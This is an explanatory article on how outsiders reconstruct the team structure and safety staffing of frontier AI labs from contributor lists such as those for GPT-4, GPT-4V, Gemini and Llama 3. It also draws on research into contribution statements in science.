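# How outsiders reconstruct the team structure of frontier AI labs from contributor lists and public records

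## What public records say about who does what at an AI lab

A frontier AI lab is a company, or a division of one, that builds general-purpose AI models at or near the current limits of the technology. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. These labs do not publish organization charts, so outsiders who want to know how many people there work on safety, and how much say those people have, must piece it together from documents written for other purposes, such as technical report credits, job advertisements, company accounts and newspaper stories.

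Most public records are evidence of a team's size rather than its influence. A lab might employ two hundred people on safety and let none of them delay a product launch, or employ ten and give their manager a veto. Outsiders can easily mistake a long list of names under a safety heading for a sign of influence.

### How the work divides

Work on a model begins with pretraining. Engineers gather a very large collection of text and train a neural network to predict what comes next in it, typically for weeks or months on thousands of specialized chips. The resulting base model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant. People write examples of good answers and rank the model's attempts, and engineers adjust the model toward the answers people preferred.

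Pretraining a model can take far more computing than the training that follows. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an early assistant called InstructGPT. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing (one such unit is a machine doing a thousand trillion operations a second for a whole day). Training the largest InstructGPT model with human feedback took 60, or less than 2% of that. Yet this second stage needed about 40 hired contractors to write and rank answers, so a stage's share of the computing is a poor guide to how many people work on it.

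People who work on safety systems deal with models that the public already uses or soon will. They train models to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use them, and test them before release. Some of that testing is red teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find its failures. OpenAI uses the name "preparedness" for testing models for severe dangers, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks. Alignment researchers do longer-term work to make models, including ones that nobody has built yet, pursue what their developers intend. Deployment means running the model on servers, building products around it, and dealing with customers.

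These categories describe kinds of work and may not match a lab's teams. Teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, for example, uses post-training methods for a safety purpose, so it could be counted as either. Any count of "safety people" therefore depends a good deal on how such work is classified.

### The records and the people who write them

A lab's technical staff write the model report, a technical paper that describes a new model and its test scores. The report also serves as advertising to customers and to researchers the lab would like to hire. It may come with a list of contributors, sometimes organized by task or role, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-4 in March 2023. Staff have good reason to want such a list because researchers build careers on public credit, but managers may prefer to keep it vague because recruiters at rival labs can use it to find people to hire.

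A lab reports a model's safety tests, risks and safeguards in a system card, which some labs call a model card. Safety and policy staff probably draft it, for regulators, journalists and outside researchers who want evidence that testing took place. If the card has named authors, the person who wrote up a test may not be the person who ran it.

Recruiters and hiring managers write job advertisements to attract applicants. The advertisements tend to describe a team's purpose and sometimes its place in the company, and in some jurisdictions they include the pay because the law requires it. An advertisement is good evidence that a lab wanted to fill a post, but it doesn't show whether the lab did. Lawyers and accountants prepare official filings, such as annual accounts or visa paperwork, because they have to, and they risk penalties for false statements. Filings are therefore probably the most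 trustworthy record of how many people a company employs, but they contain almost nothing about what those people work on, because company registrars don't ask for that information.

Evidence about who has authority at a lab comes mostly from press reports and from the published safety policies in which some labs state who must approve a release. Reporters rely heavily on current and former employees, who often have a grievance or a cause.

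### Five quantities

A credit is one appearance of a name under one task. The number of distinct people counts each person once, however many credits they have. Headcount is the number of people a team or company employs on a given date. Working time is measured in full-time equivalents (FTE), so two half-time people count as one. Authority is the power to change, delay or stop a training run or release, or to control computing power and staff. Although authority is not a number, readers often try to infer it from the other four measures.

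In an invented example, a lab's safety team spent six months on a new model. The model's contributor list has three safety headings: refusal training, red teaming and evaluations.

| Person | Credits on the list | On the team on release day | Share of the six months spent on this model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 3 | yes | 1.0 |
| Sam | 2 | yes | 0.5 |
| Tomas | 1 | yes | 0.2 |
| Uma | 2 | no, left after three months | 0.5 |
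| Vic | 0 | yes | 0 (busy with another model) |
| Wen, the manager | 0 | yes | 0.2 |
| Total | 8 | 5 | 2.4 |

The list has eight credits, shared among four people. Headcount on release day is five, because Uma has left and Vic and Wen, who are not on the list, are still employed. Working time totals 2.4 full-time equivalents. Any of these four figures could be reported as the "size of the safety team" without an arithmetic error.

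Percentages can mislead in the same way, because a writer can make safety work look larger or smaller by choosing among accurate figures. Suppose the whole contributor list has 80 credits and 50 distinct names, and the lab employs 500 people. The team then has 10% of the credits but makes up 8% of the named contributors and 1% of the company's staff.

The table doesn't show how much authority Wen has. It would be the same whether she could hold back the release until the tests were finished or could only write a memo that the chief executive might not read.

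### What researchers have learned from credits in science

Biomedical journals began asking for statements of who did what in the late 1990s, before AI labs adopted task-by-task credit lists. Scholars who study science have since used millions of these entries to work out how teams divide their labor. Scientific papers differ from model reports, mainly because they are smaller projects. But nobody has a comparable body of evidence on AI labs, and readers of lab credits could easily repeat the errors that turned up in science.

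The most common scheme is CRediT, the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, which grew out of a 2012 workshop led by Harvard University and the Wellcome Trust. It is now an American standard, and *CRediT Taxonomy* (2022), from the US National Information Standards Organization (NISO), defines its 14 roles. They include conceptualization ("formulation or evolution of overarching research goals and aims"), software, data curation, validation, funding acquisition and writing the first draft. Under NISO's guidance to researchers, one person can hold several roles and several people can share one. A journal may also ask whether each person's part was "lead", "equal" or "supporting", but that grading is optional and is not part of the standard. The scheme also does not determine who counts as an author.

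Two of the roles come close to describing authority. Supervision means oversight and leadership responsibility for planning and carrying out the research, and resources includes providing computing power. Neither includes the authority to block a paper's publication. The older scheme at the open-access PLOS journals did list "Approve Paper" as a minor task, but minor tasks together made up only 3.2% of entries under that scheme in the sample that Li, Zhang and Larivière (2023) collected for *Are research contributions assigned differently under the two contributorship classification systems*.

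That sample held 198,465 articles published in the journal PLOS ONE between 2012 and 2020. In 2016, the journal switched from five main tasks to CRediT's 14 roles. To compare the two periods, Li and colleagues mapped the new roles onto the old tasks. Authors used most tasks in much the same way before and after the switch, except for writing and the supply of resources. Earlier research that they review also found that a smaller proportion of authors took credit for the "original draft" under CRediT than had taken credit for writing the paper under the old scheme. This was presumably because the headings changed, not because scientists suddenly wrote less. Similarly, the number of names under a lab's safety headings can rise or fall just because the lab renamed or split those headings between one model and the next.

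Headings also fit some fields badly. Solen, Willett and McNutt (2026), in *Considering Contribution Statements in Visualization and HCI Research*, cite a count in which 22.5% of the 2024 publications with full text in one large database used CRediT, about 850,000 papers. They asked 21 researchers in data visualization and human-computer interaction to credit a recent paper of their own, once in their own words and once with CRediT. The sample was tiny and drawn from acquaintances, but many participants reported design work under software or resources because CRediT has no role for design. A heading such as "infrastructure" or "evaluations" in a lab's list may well also include work that had no heading of its own.

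Counting credits overstates the number of people, because one person can have several. The figures of Li and colleagues work out to about 4.2 million author-task pairs for 1.4 million author names, or three credits per name. In *Behind the Byline*, Assraf and Fire (2025) sorted free-text statements from more than 400,000 articles into the CRediT roles and got 5.6 million credits for 1.58 million names, or about three and a half per name. In teams of three, the busiest author had over three times as many tasks as the least busy, and the gap widened as teams grew. Dividing a lab's safety credits by three would therefore be a bad way to estimate its safety staff, since the same total could come from a few people with many tasks or many people with one task each.

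Credits are an even weaker measure of effort. Henry Sauermann and Carolin Haeussler, who study how scientists organize their work, surveyed more than 6,000 corresponding authors (the authors who deal with the journal) and compared author order with contribution statements in more than 12,000 articles. Georgia Tech's *Contribution statements and author order on research studies still leave readers guessing* reports that the statements described the type of work each person did but gave little information about how much, which was a particular problem when several authors shared a task. Researchers judging a paper still relied on the order of names to decide who had done the most.

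*Almost Always Unequal* (Donner and Vincent-Lamarre, 2025) uses 46,910 claims about shares of work, which are closer to a measure of working time. Applicants to two Canadian fellowship programs had to state, in bands of ten percentage points, what share of the total work on each of their publications they had done. On papers with two authors, first authors claimed 79% on average and second authors 49%, which add up to 128%. On papers with three, the average claims were 77%, 41% and 37%; scaled to add up to 100%, they become 50%, 26% and 24%. Some inflation is unsurprising from people competing for money, and the applicants were all early in their careers, but these facts don't easily explain the inequality between authors.

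Donner and Vincent-Lamarre also tried seven formulas for dividing a paper's credit among its authors. The equal split, which gives each of *n* authors 1/*n*, did worst, missing the claimed share by 32.5 percentage points on average. A formula that halves the credit with each step down the author list did best, but still missed by about 20 points. When a lab lists its contributors alphabetically, the order gives no ranking, so outsiders are left with the equal split, the least accurate of the seven.

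All of this takes the statements at face value, and authors are not very consistent about their own work. Editors of the Croatian Medical Journal checked this on 201 articles, with 919 authors, submitted between July 2001 and December 2002. They asked each corresponding author to tick, on a list of 11 contributions, what every author had done. Four to six weeks later, they sent the same form, blank, to each author individually. About 70% of the corresponding authors changed at least one answer about themselves. Only 8 of the 201 changed their answer on whether they had conceived and designed the study, but about a fifth did on whether they had drafted the manuscript. Their answers about a co-author differed from the co-author's own in 69% of cases, and co-authors ticked more boxes for themselves than the corresponding author had ticked for them.

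A lab's contributor list will probably be shorter if a project lead compiles it from memory than if staff add themselves. The form's design also affects the result. The same Croatian journal compared three designs and counted how many authors came out as "honorary", meaning their declared contributions fell short of the standard for authorship. *Author contributions to ecological publications* reports that the share was 63% with a form built on categories, 55% with an open question, and 19% with a checklist that showed which contributions would satisfy the rules.

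Scholars still use these statements because they have nothing better at that scale. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) relies on those from 117,211 PLOS ONE papers, while acknowledging that self-reports have limits. *Hidden Division of Labor in Scientific Teams* (2025) instead describes an attempt to infer who wrote which part of a paper from its LaTeX files, the source code used to typeset many scientific papers. The researchers compared the result with 14 detailed records from Overleaf, an online editor, and found a rank correlation of 0.6 between estimated contribution and actual editing. That correlation is respectable, but 14 records is a small sample, and writing a section of a model report is a small part of building a model.

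### Telling leaders from supporters

A more ambitious use of contribution statements is to recover a team's hierarchy. Xu, Wu and Evans (2022), in *Flat teams drive scientific innovation*, collected 89,575 statements from *PNAS*, *Nature*, *Science* and *PLOS ONE*. They used a clustering algorithm to sort the 25 most common activities into three groups, based on which ones the same author tended to perform together. The groups were leadership ("conceive", "design", "supervise", "interpret", "write"), direct support ("collect", "perform", "analyze") and indirect support ("comment", "discuss", "edit").

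The L ratio is the number of authors with a leading role divided by the total number of authors. It ranges from 1/*n*, for a team of *n* people with one leader, to 1, for a team in which everybody leads. The average was about 0.4, so a typical team of ten would have four leaders.

Most papers have no contribution statement, so Xu and colleagues trained a neural network to guess authors' roles from other traits, including career length, citations and number of earlier papers. Where statements existed, they confirmed about 79% of the people it labeled as leaders, and it found about 79% of the actual leaders. Its estimates of the L ratio correlated with the true values at 0.66. The researchers then applied the model to 16.4 million papers from 1950 to 2015. Flatter teams, those with a higher L ratio, produced more novel work, and the share of teams with a ratio below 0.5 rose from 50% to 70%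 over the period.

Sorting activities could work for AI labs, at least where a contributor list has specific enough headings, but guessing people's roles from their publications would work badly. An engineer who keeps a training cluster running may never have published a paper, so a model based on publications would probably classify that engineer as support. Contributor lists can also run to hundreds of names, while the largest team size that Xu and colleagues single out is 25. By leadership they mean leading a piece of research, so a safety researcher who conceives a test, supervises it and writes it up counts as a leader whether or not anybody at the company has to act on the result.

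### The InstructGPT footnote

Occasionally a paper states the team structure directly. The InstructGPT paper, from March 2022, describes how OpenAI trained a model to follow instructions. A footnote on its first page reads, "This was a joint project of the OpenAI Alignment team." The next sentence identifies the team leads by their initials, RL and JL, which match Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike in the author list.

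The paper has 20 authors, nine of them marked as primary with an asterisk. The footnote does not distinguish team members from helpers elsewhere in the company, so the team could be smaller than 20, or larger if some members worked on other things. According to a second footnote, two of the authors had since left, one for Anthropic and one for the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The acknowledgments thank ten people by name for help with infrastructure, along with "the entire OpenAI supercomputing team", whose size is not given. They also name the contractors who wrote and ranked the answers, none of whom is an author, although the method depended on their work. That list has 40 entries, but one name appears twice.

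Ouyang and colleagues explained why they considered their work alignment. They noted that companies commonly fine-tune models on human data, but usually to make a model perform well for the company's own purposes, whereas they aimed to advance the alignment of general-purpose models. Their method was post-training, so someone who classified OpenAI's staff in 2022 by the work they did would have listed the team under post-training, while someone who relied on the paper's footnote would have counted the same people as alignment researchers.

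## March 2023: the GPT-4 contributor list

When OpenAI released GPT-4, a year after the InstructGPT paper, it credited almost 280 people by task but included no footnote identifying their teams.

*GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that accepts text and images and outputs text. OpenAI omitted the model's size, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. It was far more open about who did the work, and the contributor list after the report's conclusion is detailed enough for an outsider to analyze like a small database.

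### The seven parts of the list

Six of the seven parts begin with "core contributors", each of whom has a title such as "Throughput lead", and then list tasks with only names under each. The seventh, "Additional contributions", has no core contributors.

| Part | Tasks | Credits | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 | 125 | Data, computing cluster, optimization, looking after the training run |
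| Long context | 2 | 12 | Handling longer texts |
| Vision | 8 | 67 | Image input |
| Reinforcement learning and alignment | 8 | 181 | Post-training, including human feedback, refusals and model safety |
| Evaluation and analysis | 18 | 255 | Tests of ability and safety, red teaming, the system card |
| Deployment | 10 | 89 | Servers, products, trust and safety |
| Additional contributions | 9 | 86 | Communications, legal, security, finance and other support |
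| Total | 61 | 815 | |

The credits column counts a core contributor's title as one credit. It leaves out two entries that repeat a name under the same task.

The list does not cover everybody who helped. OpenAI also thanks all its other employees, from recruiters to executive assistants, and Microsoft's safety teams, without naming or counting them. It names 41 outside experts who red-teamed early versions of the model, but the body of the report mentions more than 50, so at least ten are missing. One of the 41 is also credited with evaluating GPT-4's economic impact, so a contributor credit does not prove that someone was on OpenAI's payroll.

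### Where safety appears

Safety work appears in several parts of the contributor list, which has no separate part for safety. The reinforcement learning and alignment part includes the tasks "Model safety" and "Refusals". The evaluation and analysis part includes "Safety and policy evaluations", the in-house red teaming and the system card. The deployment part has three trust and safety tasks, which cover engineering, policy, and monitoring and response. The vision part has no safety task, but one of its core contributors is listed as "Vision Safety Evaluations lead".

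The contributor list puts refusals in the same part as reinforcement learning because OpenAI trained them during the same reinforcement learning that made the model follow instructions. Engineers collected prompts that asked for harmful things and had the model answer them. They then used GPT-4 itself to classify each answer according to a rubric written by a person, with categories such as a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal, or disallowed content. They rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and, on a separate set of harmless prompts, for not refusing.

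This part also includes the two "alignment co-leads", Ryan Lowe and Jan Leike, who also led the InstructGPT team. Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment when he resigned in May 2024, according to Fortune (2024). John Schulman is the "overall lead" of the part.

The list has no task called alignment research. Apart from the two titles and the name of the part, the word "alignment" appears only in "Alignment data", a vision task with one name under it. OpenAI had people working on scalable alignment, which means methods that should keep working as models become much more capable. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, a forum essay from about the same time, put that team at roughly seven people. Their research may have had little to do with GPT-4, in which case outsiders shouldn't expect to find it in the GPT-4 credits.

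### Turning names into a table

The first step is to extract the names, which the formatting complicates. Commas separate the names under each task, but core contributors appear one to a line with their titles directly after their names, so a program that splits the text at commas will garble them. In web versions of the report, a footnote about alphabetical order can also be appended to every heading. An extraction that handles these problems yields 817 entries.

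Two of those are repeats. Under "OpenAI adversarial testers", two people are each listed twice, once by surname and once by first name. One appears under K and D, the other under A and S. Presumably somebody sorted part of the list by first name before merging it with the rest. Removing the repeats leaves 815 credits.

The next job is to merge different spellings of one name. Five people need this:

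| Spellings on the list | Extra names if left unmerged |
|---|---|
| Michael (Rai) Pokorny, Michael Rai Pokorny, Rai Pokorny | 2 |
| Mario Saltarelli, Mario Salterelli | 1 |
| Dan Mossing, Daniel Mossing | 1 |
| Samuel Wolrich, Sam Wolrich | 1 |
| Janko Altenschmidt, Janko | 1 |

The list appears to contain 285 people until variants of the same person's name are merged, which reduces the count to 279. Software that matches similar strings would probably catch "Salterelli" but could easily miss "Janko", which is only a first name. Shortening first names to initials causes the opposite error, because it merges Shantanu Jain and Shawn Jain, who are different people.

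The report's entry on the preprint server lists 279 people, plus OpenAI itself, as authors, which agrees with the merged count. OpenAI asks readers to cite the report as "OpenAI (2023)", but some bibliographies may cite it as Achiam, Adler and colleagues (2023), after the first two people alphabetically. According to a note on the entry, OpenAI updated the author list and fixed some names. OpenAI posted six versions between March 2023 and March 2024, so anyone publishing a count should record which version they used.

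The cleaned names then go into a table with a row for each person and a column for each task, plus a column for the core contributors in each part. A cell contains 1 if the person has that credit and 0 if not. Each row's total is the number of credits that person has, and each task column's total is the number of people credited with that task. Multiplying two task columns cell by cell and adding up the results gives the number of people credited with both tasks, since only a person with a 1 in both columns adds to the total.

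"Model safety" has 26 names and "Refusals" has 14. Thirteen names appear in both, so together they cover 26 + 14 − 13 = 27 people. The Jaccard index, a common measure of similarity, divides the number of shared people by the number of distinct people, which gives 13/27, or 0.48. The index would be 0 for two tasks with nobody in common and 1 for two identical groups.

| Tasks compared | People in each | Shared | Jaccard index |
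|---|---|---|---|
| Code capability; coding evaluations | 17; 11 | 11 | 0.65 |
| Novel capability discovery; security and privacy engineering | 16; 10 | 9 | 0.53 |
| Model safety; refusals | 26; 14 | 13 | 0.48 |
| Refusals; safety and policy evaluations | 14; 24 | 10 | 0.36 |
| Model safety; the three trust and safety tasks combined | 26; 15 | 1 | 0.03 |

Nine of the ten security engineers are also credited with "novel capability discovery" in a different part of the list. That looks like a real team that spent some time exploring what the new model could do. Overlaps are useful for this sort of inference, although you can't tell from them who managed the team.

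Overlaps also give some idea of how independent the testing was. Everyone credited with coding evaluations is also credited with the model's coding ability, and ten of the 14 people who worked on refusals also worked on safety and policy evaluations. An outsider should therefore not treat the people listed under evaluation as a separate group of testers. Researchers commonly test what they have built, and the people who trained the model to refuse may well have known best where its refusals would fail.

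Only one person is listed under both "model safety" and "trust and safety." The word "safety" therefore covers two almost separate groups, one that trained and tested the model and another that wrote rules for users and watched for abuse.

### Hou's analysis

On March 19, 2023, four days after OpenAI posted the report, Hou (2023), in *Glimpse into OpenAI Org from GPT4*, counted 815 "head counts" and 284 unique names, or 2.87 "hats" per person. The 815 "head counts" are credits, not people. The list has 285 distinct spellings of names, which merge into 279 people, so Hou probably left most of the variants unmerged. Using 279 people raises the average only slightly, to 2.92.

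Credits are spread unevenly among the contributors. The average is nearly three per person, but the median is two, and 97 people, about a third of the total, have just one. Sixteen people have eight or more and together hold 17% of all the credits.

Hou noticed that 11 of the 16 busiest people had also contributed to "additional non-tech areas". In the recount, that credit was for "Blog post & paper content" in all 11 cases, so these people had helped write up the project. Hou's count therefore doesn't show that OpenAI's engineers were helping with legal or financial work.

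Hou also concluded that GPT-4 was "heavily invested" in evaluation and analysis. That part has the most credits, 31% of the total, but it is also divided into 18 tasks, compared with six for pretraining, and people collect more credits when work is split into more tasks. Two of its tasks, in-house adversarial testing and system card analysis, supply 104 of its 255 credits. An employee who spent an afternoon trying to make the model misbehave could have earned the same credit as an engineer who spent months keeping the training run going. Pretraining may well have taken more working time than evaluation, but the list doesn't show whether it did.

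### How large was the safety share?

The answer depends on which tasks count as safety work. The table starts with the two tasks in the post-training part and adds others step by step. Each person counts only once.

| Tasks counted as safety | People | Share of 279 people | Credits | Share of 815 credits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model safety and refusals | 27 | 10% | 40 | 5% |
| Plus safety and policy evaluations | 38 | 14% | 64 | 8% |
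| Plus the three trust and safety tasks | 50 | 18% | 80 | 10% |
| Plus system card and broader impacts analysis | 65 | 23% | 122 | 15% |
| Plus in-house adversarial testers | 94 | 34% | 184 | 23% |

"Model safety" on its own, with 26 people, would give 9%.

Safety and policy evaluations have 24 names but add only 11 people to the count, because the other 13 already have a credit for model safety. The trust and safety tasks have only 15 names but add 12 people. Adding up the size of each task would overstate the total and misjudge the relative importance of the steps.

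The system card step is harder to judge. It adds 15 people, some of whom probably did little on safety. Several have their other credits in security engineering or managing the release, and some may have written only a paragraph. But leaving out the system card would exclude all four people credited with "acceleration forecasting". That work concerned whether releasing GPT-4 might speed up competition between AI developers, and most people would call it safety work.

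The last step is the least reliable because the in-house testers include people whose only other credits are for system administration or arranging computing time, and occasionally testing a colleague's model does not make someone a safety specialist. The most reasonable figure in the table for roughly how many people had a substantial safety task on GPT-4 is probably 50, although it depends on OpenAI's headings being accurate.

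The share of people exceeds the share of credits in every row because the people who did safety work also did a lot of other work. The 27 people in the first row have 174 credits, or 6.4 each, more than twice the average. Only 40 of those credits are for model safety or refusals. Nineteen of the 27 have other credits in the same part of the list, such as for building datasets or carrying out the main training runs, and only two are credited solely for safety tasks.

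Suppose that each of the 27 divided their time on GPT-4 equally among their credits. Someone with ten credits, two of them for model safety and refusals, would then count as 0.2 of a person. On that assumption the whole group comes to 6.6 people, or 2.4% of the contributors, instead of 27 people and 10%. Equal division is only a guess, and a similar formula did badly when Donner and Vincent-Lamarre tested it on scientific papers. The true figure could be much higher if refusals took up most of these people's time. (It is a coincidence that 6.6 is close to the forum essay's figure for the scalable alignment team, which did different work.)

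### Why tasks are not departments

The vision part has its own "Compute cluster scaling" task with five names, four of which also appear under the same task in pretraining. Most likely, one group of engineers did similar work for both parts of the project and received credit for each, rather than OpenAI having two separate cluster departments.

The list also credits 14 people with "Foundational RLHF and InstructGPT work", earlier research on which GPT-4 depended (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). One of them has no other credit. Eight of the 14 are also among the 27 people credited with model safety or refusals, so there was considerable continuity between the earlier alignment work and GPT-4's safety training. But the list has no dates, and people can be credited for past work after changing teams or leaving the company.

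A department also has a budget and a manager and continues after a project ends, while a task on a contributor list may have lasted a week. The trust and safety tasks are probably the closest to a permanent department, because a company needs people to monitor abuse for as long as it has customers. "Refusals" might have been a team, a working group drawn from several teams, or just a heading for whoever had helped.

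### Lead titles and reporting lines

The six groups of core contributors contain 92 titles, held by 85 people. Seventy-six of these people are a lead, co-lead or vice lead, which is 27% of everybody on the list. Five of these leads have lead titles in two parts of the list. One person, for instance, is both "System card co-lead" under evaluation and "Launch safety lead" under deployment. Only two titles take the form "Manager of ... team", both in pretraining, for the optimization and dataset teams.

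At many companies, the project lead who coordinates a piece of work is not the line manager who hires people, reviews their performance and can reassign them. Leike and Lowe may have reported to Schulman, but the reinforcement learning and alignment part of the list is not evidence that they did, since "overall lead" could refer only to the work on GPT-4.

That reading can fail badly. It would also have OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman reporting to Schulman, because he is a core contributor in the same part, with the title "Core infrastructure author". Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organization chart last updated in July 2026, shows Brockman reporting to the chief executive, Sam Altman, and spending most of his time writing code. The chart is three years newer than the list, so it can't establish who his manager was in 2023, but it does illustrate that someone's place in a company can be quite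 different from their place in a project.

Press charts of this kind also cover far fewer people. Palazzolo includes just over 30 at a company of roughly 4,500, and Victor's earlier chart, *The People Who Make OpenAI Run Fast*, lists 24 key decision-makers. Journalists choose people for their power, whereas OpenAI chose its listed contributors for their work on the model.

Titles on the list are also a poor guide to later positions. Lilian Weng and then Johannes Heidecke went on to run safety systems at OpenAI, The Next Web reports. Heidecke was one of two people listed as "Refusals & model safety co-lead", which might have hinted at his later role, but Weng's title, "Applied research lead" under deployment, would not have suggested hers.

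The people with the most authority barely appear in the list. Altman, chief technology officer Mira Murati and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever have one credit each, in a group of six names under "Additional contributions" with no task listed. If contributors were ranked by number of credits, the three would tie with people who had helped with a single legal or communications task. OpenAI's credits for o1, a later model, do have a heading for leadership.

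The contributor list does not include approving the release among its 61 tasks. The closest titles are "Launch safety lead" and "Release program management lead", and OpenAI did not publish what either person could do if they thought GPT-4 was not ready.

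## September 2023 to July 2024: different rules of credit in the GPT-4V, Gemini and Llama 3 reports

OpenAI, Google and Meta each published a long contributor list in the sixteen months after GPT-4, and each company set its own rules for whom to list. Differences in the number of safety names on these lists therefore reflect those rules as much as the sizes of the safety teams.

### GPT-4V: a division for safety

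GPT-4V lets GPT-4 work with images. OpenAI brought it to ChatGPT in September 2023 and published the credits on a separate web page, *GPT‑4V(ision) technical work and authors* (2023). OpenAI had scattered safety tasks across several parts of the GPT-4 list. On the GPT-4V page, it made safety one of three main divisions, next to research and deployment, and put most executives, lawyers and communications staff in a fourth group.

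| Division | Lead titles | Credits | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | 90 | 58 |
| Safety | 3 | 24 | 19 |
| Deployment | 5 | 72 | 35 |
| Additional contributions | 0 | 24 | 24 |
| Total | 13 | 210 | 119 |

The people column adds up to more than 119 because some people appear in more than one division.

The safety division has three leads, one each for policy research, red teaming and "safety systems research", a label OpenAI does not define. The list credits 12 people under that label, with Chong Zhang as lead. Lilian Weng, a former head of safety systems at the company, is one of the other 11 and has no title, so this list is no better than GPT-4's at showing who ran a department.

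Nine of the 19 people in the safety division also have research credits, seven of them for evaluation data. Three people have credits in all three divisions: Zhang, who has a credit for ChatGPT's backend; Raul Puri, who leads both research engineering and inference infrastructure (the systems that run the finished model); and Madeline Boyd, who leads trust and safety engineering. A program that compared exact spellings would miss Boyd, because OpenAI spelled Boyd's first name three ways and used one spelling only in the safety division.

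Boyd is also the only person listed under trust and safety engineering, which OpenAI placed in deployment rather than safety. The GPT-4 list, published six months earlier, had 15 people in its three trust and safety tasks. GPT-4V added one feature to a product that already had people watching for abuse, and presumably most of them did nothing specific to images, so the shorter list doesn't show that the team shrank.

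According to OpenAI, Puri assembled the list. Puri has the most credits on it, 14, more than twice as many as anyone else. Somebody who worked on every part of a project is a natural choice to compile its credits, so the high count doesn't necessarily show bias, but a compiler probably remembers their own work best.

The size of the safety effort depends on what an outsider counts, even with a division called safety. That division has 19 of the 119 people, or 16%. OpenAI put alignment under research, with three people credited for alignment data and 18 for "deployment, alignment & post-training research". Adding both groups raises the total to 34 people, or 29%. Most of the increase comes from the larger group, whose heading combines three kinds of work, and outsiders can't tell who did which.

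The broadest safety count for GPT-4 was 34% of contributors, partly because it included the in-house testers. The GPT-4V page has only one red teaming heading for staff, "red teaming leaders", with three names. An employee who spent an afternoon attacking the model would therefore have been credited for GPT-4 in March but probably not for GPT-4V in September.

OpenAI thanks 25 outside testers by name, more than the number of people in its own safety division. It adds that taking part did not mean endorsing the company's deployment plans. This disclaimer protects the testers' reputations and suggests that OpenAI asked them to report what they found, not to approve the release.

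### Gemini 1.0: defined roles, few areas

Google first published its report on Gemini 1.0 in December 2023. The contributions section, which is easy to overlook because it comes after the references, lists many hundreds of names. The report on a later model, Gemini 2.5, has 3,295 authors.

Unlike OpenAI, Google defined its roles. A lead was "responsible for the sub-team throughout the project", a core contributor had a significant impact throughout the project, and a contributor was partially involved. These definitions combine impact with duration. The report gives no threshold for a significant impact, so someone at Google had to judge it. Program leads organized the whole effort, one person led post-training overall, and two overall technical leads, Jeffrey Dean and Oriol Vinyals, set the technical direction.

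Google gives no task or area for core contributors and contributors, who make up nearly all the names. The 34 people under "Gemini Leads" are listed by area. They cover 16 areas, including text, vision, data, reinforcement learning techniques, human data, evaluation, safety, infrastructure and operations. Safety has one lead, Jilin Chen, and operations has five. Another 44 people led work on the Gemini app, and three of them have safety in their titles.

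Google's definition of a lead implies that Gemini had a safety sub-team and that one person was responsible for it from start to finish. The same can't be inferred from the GPT-4 list, because OpenAI never explained what its leads did. The separate titles for the app also suggest that Google, like OpenAI, assigned model safety and product safety to different people. None of this shows how many people reported to Chen, or what happened if Chen thought the model was not ready.

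The share of leads working on safety can't support a claim that OpenAI took safety more seriously than Google. In the GPT-4V credits, three of the 13 lead titles (23%) are in the safety division. For Gemini, four of the 78 leads with areas (5%) have safety in their titles. But Google named co-leads for small pieces of the app, such as its automatic evaluation and the serving of the model, which increases the total number of leads and lowers the safety share.

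The list almost certainly includes some of Gemini's safety researchers without labeling them as such. The Gemini report cites *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a 2023 paper by Toby Shevlane and 20 co-authors on testing models for severe dangers. Many of the 21 worked elsewhere, but at least five, including Shevlane, are core contributors to Gemini. Searching the contributions section for the word "safety" would find none of the five. It is reasonable to guess that they did safety work on Gemini itself, but the list can't confirm it.

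#### Random order, mostly

Google also states that, within each role, contributions are equal and names are listed in random order. If so, dividing credit by author order, as Donner and Vincent-Lamarre tried, would give meaningless results here.

The leads do not follow the rule of random order. Google grouped them by area, and nine of the 16 areas have more than one lead. All nine list their leads alphabetically by first name. Infrastructure has James, Michael, Paul and Tom, and operations has Clemens, Eliza, Erica, Kareem and Megha. If the order within each area were random, the chance of all nine being alphabetical would be about one in 40 million. The names of core contributors look shuffled. Among the contributors, a stretch near the end is roughly alphabetical from A to V, and may be a batch that somebody added late.

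Exact matching can merge different people who share a name, a problem that hardly arises with OpenAI's shorter lists. Here, "Fan Yang" appears three times, once as a core contributor and twice as a contributor. At a company as large as Google these could easily be three people, and a program that removes duplicates would count them as one. "Adam Kurzrok" appears twice among the core contributors, which is more likely to be a repeat. The list includes nothing that would distinguish the two cases, so any count of distinct people is uncertain by at least a few names.

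The version of the Gemini report also matters, because Google only renamed its Bard chatbot Gemini in February 2024. A list with "Gemini App" titles must therefore be later than the original report of December 2023. The same document still describes Gemini as a cross-Google effort with members from "Bard/Assistant", Google DeepMind, Google Research, Cloud and other parts of the company, so an outsider can't treat the names as the staff of Google DeepMind.

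Google did not order names consistently in later reports. It put different people first in different versions of the report on its next model, Gemini 1.5, so some bibliographies cite it under Reid and others under Georgiev. *Gemma 2* (Riviere, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), which covers a family of smaller open models, marks the first four core contributors as equal, which implies that the order of the core list means something, and lists the other contributors alphabetically by first name. Morgane Riviere comes first on the core list but is one of the many unlabeled contributors to Gemini 1.0, so ranking Google's researchers by their place on one list would give a very different result from ranking them by the other.

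### Llama 3: time instead of teams

Meta's contributor list has no teams, tasks or areas, although it is sometimes grouped with OpenAI's and Google's lists as a source on team structure. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Grattafiori, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) sorts people only by how long they worked on the project. Core contributors worked on Llama 3 for at least two thirds of its runtime, and contributors for at least one fifth. Both lists are in alphabetical order of first name, which is why Aaron Grattafiori comes first.

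Meta had published more about its hierarchy a year earlier. The appendix to *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) lists seven people under "science and engineering leadership" and six under "technical and management leadership", followed by core contributors, with everyone sorted by last name. All 13 leaders are also core contributors to Llama 3, but there they have no titles and are scattered among 236 names, so an outsider with only the later list could not pick them out.

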